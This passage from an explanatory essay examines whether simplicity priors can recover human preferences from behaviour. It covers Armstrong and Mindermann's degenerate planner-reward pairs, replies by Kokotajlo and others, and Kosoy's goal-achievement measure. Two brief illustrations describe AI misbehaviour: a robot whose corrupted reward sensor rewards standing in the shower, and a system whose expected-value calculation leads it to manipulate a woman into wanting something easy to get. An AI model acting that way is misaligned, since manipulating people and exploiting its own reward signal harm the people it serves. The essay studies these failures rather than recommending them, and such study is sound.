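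Multiplying the measured prior by the fit to the data also predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This suggests that most of the preference for simplicity existed before training. A wider initial distribution again led to more errors on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects).

The link to Solomonoff's prior remains loose. A Lempel–Ziv measure would rate a long run of the digits of π as random, although a short program can print them. The experiments used simple networks that classify inputs, and Mingard and colleagues expect much of the success of large language models to come from other biases that arise during training. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, left open whether the connection to Solomonoff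 induction is "superficial or profound". *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) questions whether the theory can serve as an ideal for machine learning, since every learning method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

Other work from 2026 mostly supports the existence of the bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes common network designs and training methods as sharply skewed towards simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the usual practice of keeping a network's parameters small already acts as a strong prior for short programs. But the bias depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks that Damien Teney and colleagues built to favour complex functions by changing the formula each unit applies to its input. It also cites evidence that transformers, the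 networks behind most language models, favour simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn from certain noisy data.

Even a strong bias of this kind would not make every departure in the KL theorem easy for a network to represent. The theorem's policy is short to describe but may need an enormous search, while a network of fixed size does a limited amount of computation for each output. Such a network can keep some probability on silence, which takes almost no computation, but may be unable to represent a search for the highest reward. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can compute for longer, which loosens this limit.

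## Why the simplest account of behaviour does not reveal preferences

An imitator doesn't need to know what a person wants, but it copies her mistakes. If she forgets her umbrella every Monday, a perfect imitator forgets it too. Anyone who wants to help her do better has to know what she is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

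Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward function, and that preferring simple explanations does not help. They set out the argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017) and published a revised version as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

### Planners and rewards

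What people do depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, and how she pursues it by a *planner* p, which maps any reward function to a policy. So p(R) is the policy of someone who wants R and plans according to p. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a person's policy π, and form a *decomposition* of it, if p(R) = π. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30 percent, except on Mondays, when she never takes it. A credible decomposition keeps the earlier reward function (−10 for getting wet, −3 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for staying dry without it). Its planner describes her as weighing these values correctly from Tuesday to Sunday and forgetting the umbrella on Mondays.

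In the argument, the observer already knows the woman's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. This assumption favours the observer, who has no difficulty predicting her behaviour and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. The only open question is how to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Some ambiguity would remain even if she were perfectly rational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes nothing about which actions are best. *Reward shaping* is a less obvious case. Pay a walker 5 for entering the park and charge her 5 for leaving it, and any route that starts and ends outside the park has the same total as before. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

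r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. Here β is the discount on later rewards, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′.

This ambiguity is limited, because all the reward functions in such a family make the same actions best in the same world. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each standard model of how people choose. But an observer needs such a model to infer anything, and Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture the true relation between human preferences and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann examine what happens when the observer must also infer the planner.

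### Any reward function fits any policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including the one that assigns 10 to getting wet.

So a complete record of behaviour rules out no reward function. It does rule out some planners, such as one that always leaves the umbrella at home, and many combinations of planner and reward function. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues tried to infer both the planner and the reward function from the movements of simulated agents among noodle shops, vegetarian cafés and doughnut stores. One result was that either an agent's choices were very noisy or the agent was naive about its own future temptations. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as typical of what behaviour can show, namely which reward function goes with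 which planner. The inference worked fairly well because Evans and colleagues considered only six planners, none of which worked against the agent's own goals.

In Bayesian terms, the evidence that behaviour provides about R comes from the likelihood

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p,

which has no value until someone supplies the prior P(p) over planners. Suppose there are ten possible forecasts and two actions, so there are 1,024 policies. If every possible planner is equally likely, each reward function leads to each policy with probability 1/1,024. The likelihood is then the same for all reward functions, and the observer ends with exactly the beliefs about R that she started with. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, without a further assumption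 that links them.

Some agents have no obvious reward function even when an observer knows how they work. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent with two buttons, A and B, and an outsider who controls a third button, X.

An agent presses button A until someone presses button X, then presses button B until someone presses X again, and so on. Three explanations fit everything it will ever do. It may want to press A, and X forces it to press B against its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press B, and X frees it from having to press A. Or it may always be rational, and X changes which button it enjoys pressing.

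A narrower version of the problem appears in research on chatbots and their users. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with a different scale, so an observer can't tell the two users apart just by watching them.

### At least half the worst possible regret

For an observer who doesn't know R, choosing a cautious policy gives only limited protection against doing badly under it. A policy's *regret* is the value lost by following it instead of the best policy for a given reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for any policy, the worst regret over all reward functions is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have.

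The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite.

1. Choose the reward function R for which the gap D between the best policy's value and the worst policy's value is largest. D is then the greatest regret possible.
2. Under −R, every value changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the gap is still D.
3. Take any policy. Its regret under R is its distance from the top of the range, and its regret under −R is its distance from the bottom. These two distances add up to D.
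4. At least one of them is therefore D/2 or more.

Suppose the possible plans for the woman's day range in value from −10 to 10 under R. A plan worth 6 has a regret of 4 if she wants R and 16 if she wants −R. A plan worth 0 has a regret of 10 either way, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret.

Everitt and colleagues proved the theorem for an agent that sees a report of its reward that may be false. In their example, a robot finds that standing in the shower gives it the highest reported reward, perhaps because water has short-circuited its sensor. Whether it stays there or bakes cakes instead, the reward reported for its choice may be false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an observer of human behaviour, who sees the same actions whether the person wants R or −R.

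The bound concerns the worst case and treats R and −R equally. If the observer had good reason to think R was a million times more probable than −R, she could follow R and expect very little regret. Other theorems showing that no method works without assumptions usually matter much less once simple hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong once thought that Kolmogorov complexity might help here too.

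### Three degenerate pairs

A *degenerate pair* is a planner and a reward function that together fit a policy perfectly but provide no credible information about what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs for any policy π.

The *indifferent pair* consists of the planner that always returns π and a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the woman behaves as she does with the umbrella without wanting anything.

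The *greedy pair* puts all the information into the reward function, which assigns 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she is perfectly rational, and she leaves the umbrella behind on Mondays because she wants to.

The *anti-greedy pair* changes two signs. Its reward function assigns −1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The planner therefore always follows π, while the reward function implies that the agent dislikes everything she does.

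Any decomposition can be negated in the same way. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two sign changes cancel. The credible account of the woman therefore has a negation in which she loves getting wet, quite enjoys carrying an umbrella, and acts against both wishes except when she forgets.

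Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent on both Monday and Tuesday, and a woman leaves her umbrella at home on Monday but takes it on Tuesday. Accounts that attribute different wishes to her can predict this same behaviour.

| Account | What she wants on Monday | What she wants on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | to take the umbrella | to take the umbrella |
| Indifferent | nothing | nothing |
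| Greedy | to leave it | to take it |
| Anti-greedy | to take it | to leave it |
| Credible, negated | to leave it | to leave it |

A helper who believed the credible account would remind her to take the umbrella on Mondays. One who believed the greedy account would make sure nobody reminded her, and one who believed the negation would hide the umbrella all week.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

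Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields π, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each consists of that program and a little more.

The indifferent pair adds to π an instruction to ignore the reward function and a reward function that always returns zero. The greedy pair adds a line that compares a proposed action with the one π prescribes, and a loop that tries every action and keeps the best. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. None of these additions grows with the length of π.

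The length of a planner-reward pair's shortest description depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 encodes the credible pair and every other pair has an enormously long description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require the language to be *c-reasonable*, meaning that building a degenerate pair from any compatible pair, or negating a pair, never adds more than c bits to the length of the shortest description. They list the operations that these constructions use, such as applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into an indifferent planner, and negating both halves of a pair.

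The main result is that, in a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the shortest compatible pair. Let m be the length of that shortest pair in bits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and each degenerate pair built from π has at most m + c bits.

The condition excludes the invented language. If the symbol 0 encoded the credible account, a c-reasonable language could describe each degenerate pair in about c more bits by starting from that symbol, so the descriptions of those pairs could not be enormously long. The condition does not specify how small c has to be. Armstrong and Mindermann leave this to intuition, but the operations take only a few lines in most ordinary languages.

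Negating a pair also changes its description length by at most c bits. Either version can be the shorter one, because negating twice restores the original pair. Simplicity therefore gives no general reason to believe that a person wants R rather than −R.

### An example in bits

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000 bits long, and the five accounts have the following lengths. The numbers are invented. The odds compare each account with the credible one under M's weights.

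| Account | Length in bits | Odds against the credible account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1,020 | 2^180 to 1 |
| Greedy | 1,040 | 2^160 to 1 |
| Anti-greedy | 1,045 | 2^155 to 1 |
| Credible | 1,200 | even |
| Credible, negated | 1,205 | 1 to 32 |

The odds are 2^180 to 1, or about 1.5 × 10^54 to 1, and no observation can change them because all five accounts predict the same actions. Blocking a street can distinguish a goal-seeker from someone acting out of habit, but it cannot distinguish these accounts, because compatible pairs share one policy that already covers every blocked street.

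The negation is less probable than the credible account, at odds of 1 to 32, but only because this language needs five bits for the two minus signs. A language with a shorter command for minimizing than for maximizing could make the negation more probable.

Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name would not solve the problem. The planner that ignores its input forms a compatible pair with every reward function, so any reward function that takes 100 bits to describe yields a pair of about 1,120 bits. That is 80 bits shorter than the credible account, whether the function rewards staying dry or collecting bottle tops. If such pairs hold nearly all the weight, a lifetime of observation barely changes a reward function's probability.

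### Why identical predictions matter here

Scientists also meet hypotheses that make identical predictions, but this doesn't worry them. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation can favour general relativity over the angel theory. Occam's razor does, but the choice makes no practical difference, because an engineer could use either theory to calculate an orbit.

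People look for a reward function in order to act on it, and two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite actions. Similarly, someone who cares about angels might act differently if angels existed, even if their existence changed nothing that anyone could observe.

A comment on the essay shows how easily this happens with ordinary judgements. A man drinks coffee every morning, and an observer concludes that he doesn't really want it but can't wake up without it, so a weakness makes him act against his real preference. The same man has never tried heroin. If he tried it, he would behave like someone who wanted it very much, so an observer could equally conclude that he does want heroin and is making a mistake by avoiding it. Most people accept the first inference and reject the second, although his policy supports both.

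An improbable account of a person's preferences can also lead to harm if some action would be valuable enough under it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that could manipulate a person into pursuing something that is very easy to get. The system is 99 percent sure that her original wishes would still count after the manipulation, and assigns a 1 percent probability to the account on which she would then truly want the easy thing. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 under her original wishes, while manipulating her is worth 2 under those wishes and 900 under the improbable account. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 900, or about 11, which is more than 10, so the system would manipulate her.

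### What the proof leaves to conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, but not that the credible account is longer. In a c-reasonable language, the credible account could be the shortest compatible pair, up to c bits shorter than every degenerate one. If c were 20, the odds in its favour could be as high as a million to one. The 180-bit figure in the example is therefore a conjecture, and much of the argument's strength depends on it.

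The case for the conjecture starts from what a credible account contains. Given a planner and a reward function, one can calculate how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), where the maximum is over all actions a.

For the indifferent pair, B is zero in every situation because every reward is zero. B is also zero for the greedy pair, and −1 everywhere for the anti-greedy pair. For the credible account, B varies. If the chance of rain on a Monday is 40 percent, taking the umbrella is worth −3 and leaving it is worth −4, so B is −1. At 90 percent, leaving it is worth −9, so B is −6. For a real person, B would include the size of every mistake in every situation. It would also include each time she gave up something now for something later, which looks like a loss if one counts only immediate reward.

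The credible account yields both π and B, so it must be at least about as long as the shortest program for the two together. If calculating B from π takes a long program, that joint program is much longer than the shortest program for π alone, and the credible account is longer than the degenerate pairs. But if some short rule extracted B from π, the credible account might need almost no extra bits.

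Listing human biases is not enough to exclude such a rule, because the policy already includes the behaviour that every bias produces. The credible account also divides that behaviour into wishes and mistakes. Experiments on *anchoring*, the effect of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, show how much behaviour there is to divide. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes one in which business students considered products worth between $10 and $100, such as wine and computer equipment. Each student first said whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number.

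In six experiments, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that anchors such as a person's social security number strongly influenced initial valuations. Later valuations were consistent with the first, with people offering appropriately more for larger amounts, so the whole pattern could look like the result of stable preferences. A credible account of the students who priced wine has to attribute part of each price to the wine and part to the social security number, although both parts affect the students' behaviour in the same way.

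Disagreement about what is rational is a second kind of evidence. If a short rule could separate wishes from mistakes, one might expect people to have found it and to agree on its results. The *Allais paradox* is a well-known case where people disagree. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but the same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. These preferences therefore violate the *sure-thing principle*, which requires people to ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose.

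Leonard Savage made the principle an axiom of his theory of rational choice, but violated it himself when he first faced the problem. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments against the choices they had made, but violating the principle remained the most common pattern. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) were still testing whether advocating the principle leads people to obey it, using 147 subjects. Someone who violates it may be making a mistake, or may reasonably want to avoid the regret of losing a certain million, and their choices are the same in either case.

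This evidence makes a short rule unlikely but does not exclude one. People might disagree because they reason badly about rationality, not because the rule is long. A referee for NIPS, the conference that published the 2018 paper, said the submitted version made a strong assumption, that B is complex even given π, without justifying it. That version required B to add more than 5C bits of complexity, where C was a constant large enough to cover every basic operation. If C were 10 bits, B would have to add more than 50, which is plausible for a human being, but if C were 10,000 bits, B would have to add more than 50,000. The referee found a later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Some critics object instead that the credible account may itself be the shortest way to generate the policy.

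### Charging for time does not help

So far, complexity has meant only program length. If running time also counts, the greedy pair looks wasteful, because its planner tries every action and its reward function runs the whole program for π each time. If that program takes 1,000 steps per decision and there are 100 possible actions, the greedy pair needs about 100,000 steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply Kt and KT to pairs by adding the lengths of the two programs and counting their combined running time. Trying 100 actions instead of running π once adds less than seven bits to the greedy pair's complexity under Kt, but about 99,000 under KT.

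The indifferent pair's planner does not use the reward function, so it has no problem to solve and takes hardly any longer to run than π. Running the credible account's programs together is one way to compute π, and the indifferent planner can contain exactly those programs. This version of the indifferent pair is as fast as the credible account. A speed penalty may change whether a search or a habit is the best-scoring program for a person's behaviour, but the indifferent planner can use either.

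Armstrong and Mindermann describe a *wrapper* that lets the greedy pair avoid its extra running time by giving the planner the code of the reward function.

1. Write the reward function in a standard form. Its program takes a situation and an action, runs the program for π on the situation, and returns 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't.
2. Give the greedy planner a preliminary step that inspects the code of any reward function it receives.
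3. If the code has the standard form, take out the program for π, run it once and choose the action it returns. This is the action with the highest reward, so there is no need to try the others.
4. If the code has any other form, try every action as before.

The new program implements the ordinary greedy planner, since it returns the same policy for every reward function. When the reward function is in standard form, the program runs π once and spends a few more steps on the inspection, which reduces the total in the example from about 100,000 steps to slightly more than 1,000. The same wrapper works for the anti-greedy pair. Under both Kt and KT, all three degenerate pairs therefore have a complexity close to that of π.

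KT is still sensitive to small differences, since every extra step adds a full bit. If the inspection took 200 steps, it would reduce the greedy pair's weight by a factor of 2^200, and the indifferent pair would gain weight relative to it. This would change which degenerate pair had the most weight, but it would not give the credible account an advantage over all of them.

### Balancing the planner and the reward

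Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner does not exclude all three pairs. A limit on the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are only a few lines long.

Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three but admit mixtures of them. Suppose half of the information in a policy π concerns weekdays and half concerns weekends. The planner could ignore the reward function on weekdays and do what π prescribes, then greedily follow the reward function at weekends. The reward function could be zero on weekdays and, at weekends, assign 1 to whatever π prescribes. Each would then contain about half of the policy. A single program can generate both without repeating any code they share, so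 the pair needs little more than the 1,000 bits of π and a rule for recognizing weekends.

Dividing the situations differently can produce any other proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that such a mixture may not be the simplest balanced pair, but they see no reason to expect a credible account to be simpler. They add that most proposals for balance they had heard came from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards.

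They suspect, but do not prove, that similar tricks would defeat many other measures of complexity. Rohin Shah, who introduced a republished version of Armstrong's essay, notes that its proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. Machine-learning researchers discourage complicated solutions in many other ways, and he regards the argument as suggestive evidence that those would fail too.

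## Whether simplicity could still pick out the right preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair that fits a person's policy, but they conjectured without proof that the credible account is longer. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that their reasons for this conjecture are weak, and that Occam's razor may be enough after all. Other replies apply simplicity to something other than the pair, such as the process that produces the behaviour, or the goal without the planner.

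### If the credible account is the shortest program

The theorem leaves open what Kokotajlo calls the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*, that the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to run her real planner on her real reward function. Every degenerate pair contains some program for the policy. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest such program is the credible account, and a degenerate pair consists of that account plus instructions that hide it. The indifferent pair, for example, would contain a computation of the woman's actions from her preferences, plus a statement that she has no preferences.

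One commenter objected that a policy has a huge number N of decompositions about as complex as the credible one, so the credible one has about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity is not the same complexity, since adding a twist to a theory makes it longer. The arithmetic supports him for variants of this kind. The planner that ignores its input can be paired with any reward function, but the weights of all reward functions add up to at most 1. If that planner is 20 bits longer than the credible account, all its pairs together have at most about a millionth of the credible account's weight.

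Accounts that rearrange the credible one without adding to it are a greater problem. The rule "no umbrella on Mondays" can go in the planner, as forgetfulness, or in the reward function, as a dislike of carrying umbrellas on Mondays, and both versions take about the same number of bits. If ten rules could each go in either place, there would be 1,024 accounts of roughly equal length.

Sometimes one explanation is shorter. If the woman also leaves her keys and lunch behind on Mondays, a single rule about forgetting covers all three, whereas separate dislikes would need three rules. But a general dislike of carrying things on Mondays would be just as short.

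In his reply to Kokotajlo, Armstrong compares the competing accounts to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank sheet, and the other into the same picture and a second, detailed one. The shared picture stands for the person's policy, and the detailed one for the full set of their biases. The file with both pictures has to be larger unless the policy largely determines the biases. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes the point in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy already computes the biases, including them adds almost nothing to the file's size. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but he counts people's failure to find any simple way to derive biases from behaviour as evidence against it.

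He is also not very worried about the three degenerate pairs, because a designer could exclude them with two bits of information. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. He argues that by the time the designer had excluded all of those too, the designer would have written out the credible account by hand.

### The parallel with physics

Kokotajlo also argues that the case against Occam's razor proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, where L(C) = E. This split has degenerate versions too, such as an empty void with a law that E then happens, or initial conditions that contain all of E with laws that do nothing. Both versions can use the shortest program for E, so neither is much longer than the shortest possible pair. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude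 that simplicity cannot identify the laws of physics.

He applies Armstrong and Mindermann's reasons for the conjecture to this case. Their first reason is that the credible account is complicated. The laws of physics are complicated too, and what matters is whether anything shorter generates the same events. Their second is that the credible account contains more information than the policy. The laws and initial conditions also contain more information than the history, such as what would have happened if the universe had started differently, but they may still be the shortest way to generate that history. Their third is that people have searched for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. Physicists have not finished their search either, and they don't carry it out by testing programs in order of length.

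Physicists want predictions, and a degenerate split predicts E as well as the real laws do. But Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, someone might ask whether any missiles would have flown if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The void's law produces E whatever the initial conditions are, so the degenerate split implies that posting the codes would have been harmless.

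Another commenter pointed out that a universal predictor can handle such questions without any split, if it is given the record so far, followed by a video of the codes going online, and asked what comes next. Armstrong answered similarly that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power could complete the task by predicting every event, including the results of experiments nobody performed, but an observer who could predict everything a person would do in any situation would still have to decide which parts of her behaviour expressed her wishes.

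A third commenter pointed out what seems to be the most important difference between laws of nature and planners. A law of nature turns each state of the world into the next, so a single history contains an enormous number of examples of the law. A planner turns a reward function into a whole policy, but each person supplies only one example, and the reward function is hidden. To learn a person's planner the way physicists learn laws, an observer would have to see it work on reward functions that the person doesn't have.

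This also makes the sufficiency hypothesis more plausible for physics than for people. A short physical law saves bits every time the program reuses it. But if a person's reward function never changes, a program can merge it with the planner without loss, so compression gives no reason to separate them.

### Whether people contain a reward function

Some programs have separate parts for planning and reward. A chess program may contain one routine that rates positions and another that searches for moves leading to good ones. The sufficiency hypothesis requires the shortest description of a human to have a similar structure. The commenter who raised the 1/N objection would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximize and that drove their behaviour.

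Armstrong regards the split as an intentional stance an observer adopts to predict a person or to satisfy her preferences, not as a natural fact about her. Kokotajlo is less sure of this, but he doubts his own hypothesis for a related reason. He expects better theories of the brain to describe many components instead of two. People will then disagree about which components a helper should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on, and he thinks philosophical argument may be needed to settle this. He complains that Armstrong and Mindermann gave weak evidence for a conclusion that may well be true.

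They also cite evidence that human judgements vary, which raises a further difficulty for simplicity. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. The shortest program for a person's policy does not depend on who is judging her, so if two reasonable judges divide her behaviour differently, simplicity can agree with at most one of them.

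Kokotajlo offers an example in which simplicity seems to track motives. A man claims to care about the poor, but he gives little, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. His claim could be defended with a special explanation for each of these facts, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. Anyone who finds this convincing appears to be using Occam's razor to infer a preference. However, neither account is degenerate, so the example shows that simplicity can help to choose between credible accounts, not that it would lead anyone to one.

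He also suggests that a speed prior may suit a finite mind better than M does. Under M, the shortest program for a person's policy might simulate a world and copy the policy from a message written by beings there, as in the argument that M is malign. Such a program contains neither the person's planner nor her reward function.

The commenter who doubted that people contain a reward function also had doubts about a speed prior. The credible account would still have to be the best program under that prior, and penalizing computation time may make this less likely, as it did for the goal-seeking account of the woman's walk to work. If the best program for her behaviour is a stored habit, it contains no reward function to recover.

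### Looking inside the agent

An observer could study the process that produces a person's behavior instead of compressing the behavior itself. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix, using the example of a poker hand between Alice and Bob.

The cards face up on the table are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, so she has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his two cards were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means the better hand wins the money.

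She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. These two motives give exactly opposite reward functions in this hand. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an algorithm for each motive.

- The money algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above one half.
- The love algorithm estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below one half.

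The cards suggest that she will win, and Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose, so both algorithms lead her to call. The call doesn't show which motive she has, but reading her algorithm would.

Watching more hands could also distinguish the two algorithms. If Alice knew Bob's cards, for example, the money algorithm would call only when she was ahead. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who judge motives this way are already making large assumptions. To treat a call with a winning hand as evidence that Alice wants money, we have to assume that she isn't trying and failing to lose.

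Including the internal process in the data excludes the original indifferent pair, which describes what Alice does but not how she decides. But someone could construct a new indifferent pair whose planner carries out every step of the money algorithm and whose reward function is zero. Simplicity alone therefore still has the same problem, which Armstrong's agent with two buttons also illustrates.

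Neither of Alice's algorithms contains a reward function. A reader infers one from the direction of the comparison and the names of the variables. If someone changed "chance of winning" to "chance of losing" throughout the money algorithm, a computer would carry out the same steps, but a reader would infer that Alice wants to lose and misreads her cards.

This is an instance of the *symbol grounding* problem, the problem of explaining how a symbol inside a system comes to mean something outside it. Inferring that the variable stands for the chance of winning because it rises when Alice's cards are good assumes that her estimates are roughly right. It could also stand for the chance of losing, in which case her estimates are backwards. The problem is harder for a brain, because nobody knows what its "symbols" are, let alone what they stand for.

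### Scoring a goal by how hard it is to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents that starts from AIXI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she grants that a greedy account fits any policy, but she disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and argues that behaviour can reveal what an agent wants. She proposes looking for a simple goal that the agent achieves much better than chance.

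Let U be a utility (or reward) function, and let U(π) be the expected utility of policy π. Let π′ be a policy drawn at random from some prior ξ over policies. Kosoy measures how well π serves U by

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(U(π′) ≥ U(π)).

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π, then g is 10 bits. The probability that an agent with policy π has the utility function U is then proportional to

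2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

A goal's probability doubles with each bit of success at achieving it and halves with each bit needed to describe it. Without the penalty for description length, anything could count as an expert at something. For example, a table does extremely well at the goal of being exactly that table, but a utility function for that goal has to specify the whole table, so it is very long and heavily penalized.

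The formula does not include the planner, so the measure compares goals instead of pairs. It gives the following results for the woman with the umbrella.

| Account | Goal | Random policies that do at least as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | none | all | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | to avoid doing what she does | all | 0 |
| Credible, negated | to get wet | almost all | close to 0 |
| Credible | to stay dry with little carrying | few | high |
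| Greedy | to do exactly what she does | only her own policy | highest possible |

The measure rejects the indifferent account because no policy can fail at a goal that treats all outcomes alike. It rejects the anti-greedy account because the woman's own policy is the worst possible one for that goal. It also separates R from −R, which description length alone cannot do. The planner that ignores its input is no longer a problem either. If the proposed goal is to collect bottle tops, the woman does no better at it than a random policy would, so the length of the goal's description counts against it and no success offsets that.

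### Which policies count as random

Whether the greedy account fails depends on ξ. Suppose first that all policies are equally likely. The woman's policy covers some number of situations, with two possible actions in each. A 1,000-bit program generates the policy, and the greedy utility function takes 1,020 bits. The credible utility function takes 100 bits. All situations matter equally, and she takes the action it ranks higher in 95 percent of them. The table shows g minus K(U) for the two goals.

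| Situations | Credible | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,432 − 100 = 1,332 | 2,000 − 1,020 = 980 |
| 10,000 | 7,142 − 100 = 7,042 | 10,000 − 1,020 = 8,980 |

The greedy goal scores higher than the credible goal from about 3,200 situations onward. Every mistake counts as something she wanted under the greedy goal, so she achieves it perfectly, while under the credible goal her mistakes reduce g in proportion to the number of situations. A real person could face far more situations than there are bits in any description of her, so with equal weights on policies, the measure would probably assign her the goal of doing whatever she does.

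A simplicity prior over policies changes this result. If each policy π′ has weight 2^(−K(π′)), her own policy has weight 2^(−1000). Her policy is always among those that do at least as well as hers, so g cannot exceed 1,000 bits for any goal. The greedy goal then scores at most 1,000 − 1,020 = −20, however many situations there are. The credible goal can still have a positive score, because its description is short. With this prior, the measure can exclude all three degenerate accounts.

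But the same prior limits the score of every other goal. A program that searches for the best policy for U needs only the description of U and c bits of search code, and it does at least as well as any person. So g is at most K(U) + c, and the score is at most c, however skilled the agent is. A reader raised a version of this objection in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*. Even where no program can find the exact optimum, a short program can specify an enormous amount of computation and get close to it. Some very capable agents could therefore have low scores.

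Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts the computation required. Exhaustive search would then no longer count as a simple way to match a person, and an agent would get credit for doing well quickly. The form of the penalty for computation matters here, as it does for speed priors, because a logarithmic penalty would raise the limit on the score only slightly.

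### What the measure assumes

The measure separates R from −R on the assumption that people tend to succeed at what they want. A gambler who wants money but loses more than she would by betting at random gets a high g for the goal of losing money. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same criticism of economists who read preferences directly from choices, since failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean the person wanted to fail. Kosoy's measure allows for some failure, as long as the person still does better than most random policies, but it can't identify the goal of someone who consistently does worse.

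The value U(π) is an average over possible worlds, so using it also requires choosing which worlds to include. Researchers who adapted the measure in 2022 could not decide between the worlds that the observer thinks likely and all worlds weighted by simplicity. Under the first option, if the person is about to die in every likely world, no policy achieves much and the test provides little information. The second gives most of the weight to simple worlds, so it favours agents that perform well in extremely simple, unrealistic ones.

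The same researchers doubted that one bit of success should count as much as one bit of description, and suggested testing simpler agents to find the right balance. They also proposed that the probability of a goal should rise with g up to a point and then fall, because people are capable but not perfect. This would count against the greedy account, which treats everyone as perfect, but it would also add an estimate of human competence to the formula by hand.

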